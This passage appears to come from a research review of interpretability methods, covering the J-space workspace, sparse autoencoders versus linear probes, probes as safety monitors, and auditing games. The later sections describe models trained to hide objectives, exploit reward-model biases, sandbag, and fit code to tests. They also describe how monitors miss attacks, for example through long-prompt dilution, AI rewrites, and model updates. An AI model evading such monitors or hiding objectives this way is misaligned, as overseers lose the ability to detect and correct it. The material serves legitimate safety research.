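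The division between flexible and automatic tasks is the weakest part of this argument. The team chose tasks for which the division seemed clear, and admits that it cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space. It also suggests that one could define automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space, but then the claim that they survive without it would be true by definition. Testing the theory requires a way to sort tasks before the experiment that does not depend on the result.

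The results for broadcasting are also mixed. If many circuits read from the same workspace, swapping "France" for "China" should change the answers about capital, language and continent, and it did. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps like this produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept was weakly present in the J-space.

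### How closely it resembles the brain's workspace

The J-space has meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Before that range the lens shows mostly noise, and after it the lens shows mostly the next token. Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the lens itself had created the starting point by feeding the model blends of two country names and measuring the activations directly. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the depth onwards, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed.

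They also looked for the components that spread J-space content. The blocks of neurons in the middle layers amplified the lens's directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, though this may partly be because the lens picks directions that affect the final layer. A test on attention heads is more convincing. When the team disabled the 1% of middle-layer heads that were best at copying J-space content between positions, the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads did not reduce it. Disabling the copying heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

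Two neuroscientists who helped develop workspace theory assessed the work in an invited commentary. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark but describe several differences from the brain:

- In the brain, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way that they call ignition. The draft they first read did not establish this, and the experiment with blended countries came later. They now see signs of it but consider it not fully demonstrated.
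- People can hold three or four items in mind, while the J-space holds about 25 active directions. Many of these are related words for one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer.
- The theory predicts specialised workspace neurons with long connections. The J-space uses the same neurons as everything else.
- Brain activity circulates and sustains itself. A transformer passes information through its layers once per token, although its depth and the text it writes may partly make up for this.

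Dehaene and Naccache know the theory as well as anyone, but they are hardly neutral about evidence for it, and they exchanged several rounds of comments with the team while the work was still changing. Their list also omits a more basic doubt, that the special set of representations shown by the experiments may not form a single workspace. Several separate channels, each carrying information that the model can put into words, could produce many of the same results. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate modules for a workspace to connect, and they have not identified what lets a representation enter the workspace.

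The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two unconnected words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, and no one can interpret some of its readings.

Even so, the hypothesis led to a prediction that a list of features would not have suggested. If the model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, training it on what it *would* say about a task should change how it does the task. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to give an ethical reflection when interrupted during its work and asked for one, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an agent had invented a software bug. Training reduced its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the ethics-related directions from its J-space raised the score back to 0.22. Removing them from the original model had no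 effect. In a second test, on role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the directions raised it to 0.23, but also raised the original model's score to 0.48, so some of that effect was unrelated to the training.

### Directions for a model's character

Other work looks for persona directions, which are directions in activation space that correspond to a character trait or role. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found such directions for malice, flattery and making things up. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, averaged the activations over each set of replies, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made the model show the trait more.

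*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) did this for 275 roles, such as consultant or ghost, in three open models. The main direction along which the roles differed corresponded to how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that chatbots normally present. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity.

Principal component analysis always produces a main direction, and the result depends on which roles researchers include, so finding one doesn't establish that a single number tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual character. Such a number would be a remarkable simplification. The steering results support a causal effect, but the effect isn't unique to persona directions, since strong pushes on single neurons in the *Neuron Persona Library* also changed who Qwen3-8B claimed to be. Like those neurons, persona directions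 need to be tested at normal strengths and compared with random directions.

Gurnee and colleagues compared a model trained only to predict text with the same model after the further training that turns it into a chatbot. Both had a J-space, but only the chatbot's reflected the assistant's point of view. For example, words for empathy or concern appeared there while the chatbot was still reading the user's message. The J-space and the assistant character therefore seem to be separate structures that form at different stages of training.

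### What recurs from one model to another

How useful these findings are for other models depends on how universal features and circuits are. Olah describes the two extremes. If they are fully universal, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them that would apply to future models. If they are not universal at all, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that developers stop replacing them every year.

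One way to measure universality is to run two models on the same text and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) did this for GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found counterparts in the other models for 1–5% of neurons. That figure is a lower limit on what the models share. For example, one model might use one neuron for "hot" and another for "cold", while a second model represents each as a different mixture of two neurons. No individual neurons would match, even though the two models contain the same information in the same arrangement.

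Another method compares the arrangement as a whole. Researchers measure how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the two models' similarities. For "hot" and "cold" the two models would match perfectly. But two random networks given the same words could also score high, so a high score means little without a random-network baseline, as with Heap and colleagues' label scores.

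The strictest test is whether an explanation of one model predicts what an intervention will do in another. Some evidence suggests that this works for vision models' simplest features and for induction heads, but the results for whole circuits are discouraging. Even for modular addition, different training settings can lead to different mechanisms. The J-space results held up in three Claude models, but these come from one company and presumably have much in common. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

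Simon and colleagues count behaviour that recurs across systems as one of five signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging. They expect this theory to resemble physics, describing training through coarse statistics, and mechanistic interpretability to resemble biology. But systems with similar statistics may still have different circuits, just as gases made of different molecules can obey the same law.

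### Large or small first?

Researchers on both sides of this dispute want to understand large-scale structure, and disagree mainly about how to reach it. The case for starting there rests partly on compression. Simon and colleagues observe that a map as detailed as the world would be of little use, and a list of a billion features has the same problem. Equivariance shows how much a good pattern can shorten a description. The patterns found in language models have done this less well so far, because the J-space leaves at least 90% of the variance in activations undescribed. Much of that variance may reflect routine processing, as the J-space team's analysis of autoencoder features suggests, but a pattern that covers the usual cases won't reveal a rare trigger that belongs to no family of features.

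Another argument for studying general structures first is that they should carry over to new models, while a circuit may have to be found again after every release. This is plausible but mostly untested. Induction heads are the only well-studied case in language models, and they are small enough that people who favor studying circuits first can also cite them as evidence.

The third argument is that the properties that worry people, such as a model's goals or honesty, belong to the whole model. Nobody has derived such a property from a catalogue of circuits, and the reflection experiment succeeded at the level of the whole model without one. But Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space. Models handle line breaks without it, and the same might be true of a bad habit repeated often enough in training.

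Olah defends starting with small parts because it is easy to find convincing evidence for a mistaken idea about a network. For example, someone who expects an image classifier to have a dog-head detector can train a linear probe that seems to find one in a layer where none exists yet. The probe works because the layer's detectors for snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well. He thinks small circuits give researchers a foundation for checking larger claims, even if most of the interesting work eventually happens at a higher level.

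Interventions only partly answer this worry. If researchers swapped the false dog-head direction for a cat-head one, they would also change the snout and the fur, so the classifier might well output "cat" and the experiment would seem to confirm a feature that doesn't exist. The "spider" direction could likewise be a blend of finer features that happen to work together. Gurnee and colleagues' data hints at this. In some layers, the autoencoder features closest to the J-space were amplified more than the lens's directions, and they conclude that the lens only partly captures the real workspace.

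Olah expected large structures in language models to stay hidden until researchers had dealt with superposition. The J-space study found one before then by starting from a property of the whole model, and it used autoencoders only for additional checks. This is evidence against a strict rule that researchers must study the small parts first. But the study doesn't explain how information gets into the workspace, and explaining that will probably require circuits, so it doesn't show that researchers can skip the small parts.

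The case for studying structure first would be much stronger if someone applied the lens to another developer's model and correctly predicted in advance which tasks would fail without the J-space. It would be weaker if random networks showed the same patterns, or if the J-space turned out to be several largely unrelated mechanisms. Olah proposes judging a science of small parts by whether it can predict where a large-scale law fails, as molecular physics does for the ideal gas law when a gas turns into a liquid. The failure of number words in the broadcasting test is a good opportunity to apply this standard. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens has the wrong directions for them. A circuit-level account of how Claude represents small numbers should show which explanation is right.

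## Head-to-head comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

Even a correct account of how Claude represents small numbers might be less useful in practice than a simpler method. Suppose a team trains a sparse autoencoder and finds a feature for harmful requests that is active on 90% of them. A linear probe fitted to a few hundred labelled examples might catch 99%. A fair comparison has to include the probe's result, and the researchers have to put as much effort into the probe as into their own method.

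Practical tasks also don't require a list of the model's true features, because people can label a request as harmful without knowing anything about features. In early 2025, three teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on such tasks, and the simpler methods did better in all three comparisons.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that if sparse autoencoders will eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible that other methods do not. They tested this on the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A prompt with harmful intent counted as harmful even if it contained a jailbreak, wording designed to get past a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that only asked the model to repeat a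 dangerous request in capital letters.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training set. The team expected the autoencoder to have an advantage on this test because an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activations, might learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few of the autoencoder's features would have to rely on meaningful concepts, which should carry over better to new data.

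The linear probe generalized better than the probes built on dictionary features. The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single dictionary feature could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fitted it well but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

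The team helped explain the difference by training an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations. The score fell by 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind and by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly on new kinds of data, which a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed.

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment", but kept the autoencoders as a tool. They did so because several other teams had also found negative results, and because clear wins over good baselines were rare and mostly came from niche tasks. They did not think their own result alone justified the change.

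### Adding one more tool to the toolkit

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered far more tasks, using 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. Its main test, the "quiver of arrows", simulates a researcher choosing a method. The researcher tries five standard classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations, picks the one that does best on validation data, and scores it on separate test data. The team then added sparse autoencoder probes to the options and repeated the test. An extra option can lower the test score, because a method may do best on the validation data by luck.

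With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result fell slightly. The team then tried conditions where interpretable features might help more. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the training labels. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions.

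They also did worse than ordinary probes on average across eight datasets in which the test data differed systematically from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on test text translated into French. The label was accurate for English but did not indicate that the feature was inactive on the French phrase.

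The study also shows how a weak baseline can mislead. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Their baseline used the highest value of each raw activation dimension, which is not very informative because a single raw dimension usually has no particular meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest activations for the autoencoder probes, those probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when they read only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that learned which tokens to weight most. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" until they looked harder for a good baseline.

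### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from the labels of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. The detection test included passages that use a related word in a different sense.

For steering, another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

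score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a rating of 0 on any point makes the overall score 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question.

| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
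| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The word-counting method, which doesn't use the model's internals, scored almost as well on the detection test as the methods that do. This suggests that the artificial passages often revealed the concept through their vocabulary. The ranking of the best detectors is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on harder cases.

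The last two rows show that much of the autoencoders' detection problem came from their labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels favour individual words over abstract ideas. When they ignored the published label and used the training examples to find the best feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, which illustrates that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

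### Why probes win when there are labels

Probes and autoencoders are trained for different purposes. For an activation x and a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, the two training objectives are roughly:

probe: minimise −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p is the probability the probe gives to "present"

autoencoder: minimise |x − x̂|² + a penalty for using many features

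Only the first contains y, so training doesn't push the autoencoder to represent harmful intent unless that reduces its total error. In the earlier example, the dictionary explained 90% of the variance but dropped the number that determined the answer. A probe trained on the answers would give all its weight to that number.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that an autoencoder's output contains less information than the activations it came from, so a classifier that uses it starts at a disadvantage.

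A concept may also be spread over many dictionary features. Suppose 100 features each provide weak, independent evidence of harmful intent, and each feature's average differs by 0.3 standard deviations between harmful and harmless prompts. One feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.58, 20 combined would give 0.83, and all 100 would give 0.98. A linear probe can in effect combine them all, but a probe restricted to a few features has to leave out most of the evidence. One explanation that Smith and colleagues consider is that harmful intent is a loose mixture of many things, which would cause this problem even with a perfect dictionary. They also suspect that current dictionaries lack some of the relevant directions, and they could not determine how much each problem contributed.

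Getting labeled data is no longer a major obstacle either. In *AxBench*, artificial training examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so the training set for one concept cost under a cent. Anyone who can describe a concept can usually train a probe for it, though artificial examples may not resemble the cases that matter.

Prompting has a separate advantage in steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions, such as a request to mention baseball. Changing a model's activations may push it into states it never normally reaches.

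Linear probes, like all probes, cannot distinguish combinations of concepts that produce identical activations, such as "A and C" and "B at 62%" in the pentagon. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested a related problem. The training data paired concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data paired concepts 1 and 3. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both failed on the new combination. Sparse coding, which searches separately for a sparse explanation of each activation, recovered the concepts. This suggests that some of the autoencoders' failures come from their fast, fixed encoder and not from the idea of sparse features. But sparse coding is not a complete solution, because the simplest explanation in the pentagon was wrong.

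### A partial recovery for steering

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the *AxBench* steering result. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each of 11 sites, they looked for dictionary features in Gemma 2 9B that were active on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

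On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench* and far above the original autoencoder scores, though prompting still did better. One filter, taken from earlier work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, selected features for their likely effect on the output. Removing it made little difference, so features that matched a tag well tended to make the model write about that topic.

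However, the comparison with LoRA is uneven. The LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts, while the new features have simpler labels and were chosen because they matched those labels well. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so LoRA might have improved too. The study shows convincingly that some dictionary features steer much better than *AxBench* suggested, but not that a dictionary will contain such a feature for whatever concept a user needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for checking a feature's label than for controlling a product.

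### Finding what nobody thought to label

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think they concern the wrong kind of task. They distinguish acting on a concept the researcher has already named, as in detection and steering, from discovering which concept is relevant. For example, someone who wants to know which headlines attract clicks could easily train a probe for surprise if the concept were suggested to them, but they might not think to test it themselves, even though they understand what surprise is.

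A dictionary can supply such suggestions because it lists many concepts that nobody had to specify in advance. Researchers can then check which concepts predict the outcome they care about. Peng and colleagues describe how Movva and others used this approach to find concepts that predict engagement with news headlines and party differences in US congressional speeches. The dictionaries for these texts had features for protests, how-to questions, and criticism of Congress for inaction. The inaction feature appeared in speeches with quite different wording, such as a complaint about kicking the can down the road and a remark about good men who do nothing. Peng and colleagues' second example of discovery is Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

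DeepMind's own project provides a small but convincing example of an autoencoder exposing a flaw in a dataset. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions, so a probe could have scored well partly by relying on punctuation. The team corrected the data before training its final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent result. Smith and colleagues are not sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

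Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes but reproduced them with simpler methods. An autoencoder feature for punctuation scored 0.82 at distinguishing ChatGPT's text from human text in one dataset. It led the team to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. An ordinary linear probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation and could have led them to the same discovery.

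Their other example is more favourable to autoencoders. A feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. An ordinary probe also revealed many of these mistakes, but the single feature was considerably more accurate than the probe on the sentences with wrong labels. This makes sense because the probe was trained to match the labels, including the wrong ones, whereas the autoencoder learned its feature without them.

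The distinction between known and unknown concepts therefore explains much of the evidence, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are the best way to discover unknown concepts. The natural alternative is to have a language model read the headlines and propose explanations itself. Discovery is also harder to score than detection, because nobody knows how many important concepts a method missed, and repeated runs with different seeds suggest it could be many.

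### Probes as cheap monitors

Linear probes did so well in these comparisons that developers have begun to use methods derived from them in products. This is not a success for mechanistic interpretability under the stricter definitions of the field, but it is the clearest case of information from inside a model improving a practical safety system.

Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running a model, since they reuse activations that the model has already calculated. A developer can instead have a second language model read every conversation, but this may double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separately trained language models in this way, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

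Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because a security engineer and an attacker may ask about the same vulnerability. The researchers compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. The overall error in the table counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

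| Classifier | Overall error | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed attacks rewritten by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.7% | 0.7% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| The team's selected probe | 2.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 6.2% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |

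The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues write in places that their best probes outperform the language models, but in their main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did slightly better. They also describe the performance as "comparable", which is more accurate, particularly since the margins of error are wide.

The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens that each score 5, and the prompt also contains 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1. The whole prompt then averages about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would score without the attack. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the surrounding code cannot lower the score.

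Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a long prompt contains many chances for a false alarm. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. An ordinary attention probe did well when the team trained it on long prompts, but training was then 22 times as expensive.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks. Based on its miss rate on short attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them, but it would also raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes informed by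 this work in Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Claude Sonnet 4. Its linear probe was nearly as robust to jailbreaks as a separate classifier, and combining the two improved robustness and reduced costs.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) extended the approach from detecting dangerous users to detecting dangerous models. Its probes detected sabotage and deception better than every text monitor given only the model's actions, and cost much less to run. But false alarms may limit their use in practice. A probe of this kind also can't be more accurate than the model's own beliefs, because a model that wrongly believes a statement is true may show no sign of deception.

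### When the data or the model changes

A probe with a near-perfect score on one kind of unfamiliar data can still do badly on another. DeepMind's linear probe scored 0.999 on two jailbreaks that were not in its training data, while a linear probe in the Gemini study missed 70% of known jailbreaks. The two studies used different tasks, models and probes, but the contrast shows how much the score depends on which changes from the training data the researchers test.

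Deception probes have a similar weakness. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples learned shortcuts and failed after trivial changes in style. Adding training examples in four other styles made the probes work on styles they had not seen, so this failure can be at least partly fixed. However, the probes detected that the model had been instructed to deceive, whether or not it went on to deceive anyone. A detection may therefore be useful as an early warning, but it doesn't show that the model lied.

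Some probes hold up better when prompts change. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe detected when a model had confused which facts in a prompt belonged together. Without retraining, it remained more informative than the model's own confidence in all six models when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of distracting material, and in five when they made two changes at once. None of these changes was designed to defeat the probe, which would be a much harder test. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

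Updating a model can also change the activations that a probe reads. Suppose the probe's scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the developer flags any prompt that scores above 3. About 0.13% of harmless prompts are flagged. If an update raises every score by 1, including those of harmful prompts, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to 2.3%, about 17 times as high.

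*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared ways to detect when a model update breaks an existing probe. Checking whether the probe still ranked prompts correctly missed most of the damaging updates. A general test for changes in the activations caught most of them but also flagged about half of the harmless updates. The best check was to run a trusted set of harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many the probe flagged at its existing threshold. This takes little compute and doesn't require understanding what changed inside the model, but it only detects a rise in false alarms. An update that lowered every score would reduce false alarms while causing the probe to miss more attacks, so a developer would also need to test the probe on known attacks.

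## Auditing experiments and safety assessments of deployed models

A safety audit has to look for problems that nobody has described yet, whereas a developer can test a probe on known attacks. Investigators want to know whether a model has learned a harmful aim or habit, but the model may behave well whenever they question it. To find out which methods help, researchers run auditing games, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another group, or an AI agent, looks for it without knowing what it is.

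### The model that put chocolate in recipes

The best-known auditing game comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses the model and describes its training. The model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this.

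*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. The auditing game does not show how much interpretability tools contributed, because a team that already knows the answer cannot repeat the game without them.

Later experiments suggest that access to the training data mattered a great deal. Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an agent with direct access to the early training data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. A flaw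 that nobody planted may not come from a set of documents that is so easy to find.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* made the auditing game repeatable. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each version learned its behaviour from either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. The team then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

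The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and, in most tests, use one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied pieces of text | No | 58.0% |
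| Having the model write the user's side of many conversations | No | 53.2% |
| Having the model complete many replies that another AI has begun | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated behavioural tests | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not look inside the model. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and none of the tools that looked inside the model helped find it. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

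Internal tools helped under easier conditions. On models that had learned from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. The investigator found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation describer. Two text-only tools reached 15.

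The comparison was somewhat uneven because the best text tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts, while the sparse autoencoder and the activation describer used only 50 generic ones. Without the second AI, the same text techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the other two tools might also have done better with more varied prompts.

The investigator agent also failed to use some good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing code to fit the tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve.

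Questioning a model is not always enough on its own to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify those that underperformed on purpose.

### Asking questions about activations

A list of features leaves the investigator to work out what they mean together. An activation describer instead produces sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The question contains a placeholder for each activation, and after an early layer the method adds the activation v to the copy's own activation h at that position:

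h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at comparable strength.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions in the original model's prompt, such as what tone the assistant should take. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the copy had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it had received. These last examples need no labels, so researchers can make them from any text.

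The oracle was then asked questions about models with trained-in secrets, though it had not been trained on activations from such models. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For hidden instructions written in base64, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best method based on questioning for two of the three kinds of secret.

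An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the text the model was reading and answering from that, without revealing anything about the model's processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the input text matched or beat activation describers at extracting facts about that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names this problem as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The secret words are a better test because they did not appear in the text.

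Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and do not indicate the confidence of their answers. A question can suggest a plausible answer to the oracle, as when an investigator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns by reconstruction, but it uses text instead of a list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average error:

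L = average of |h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. For each activation, the verbaliser of an open-model NLA writes several descriptions, and training favours those that led to the closest reconstructions. Nobody has to label what the activation means.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started this process from ordinary language models, some runs produced garbled text. So they first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this step, the NLAs explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. The team acknowledges that the summaries introduce unknown biases. Some apparent insights into a model could therefore reflect Claude's assumptions about how language models think.

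The verbaliser could hide information in a private code. To test this, the team paraphrased its descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

The team also gave an NLA to an AI agent investigating the model that added chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the underlying motive 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When it succeeded, it typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, which referred to known biases of reward models.

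This is good evidence that describers can reveal a planted motive, but the conditions were favourable. The team used a layer where earlier work had found features for reward-model bias, and descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know which layer to choose. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it too had learned from the Oxford documents and may have recalled them. The team had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals.

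### Catching invented descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), researchers at several European universities and IBM, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. For example, one text gave the musician Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but one NLA called him Kristopher Ellis and then gave other names.

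The same descriptions were still informative. An AI judge that saw only a description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. A claim that the source text doesn't support can also still be true of the model, because the text cannot confirm statements about what the model is computing.

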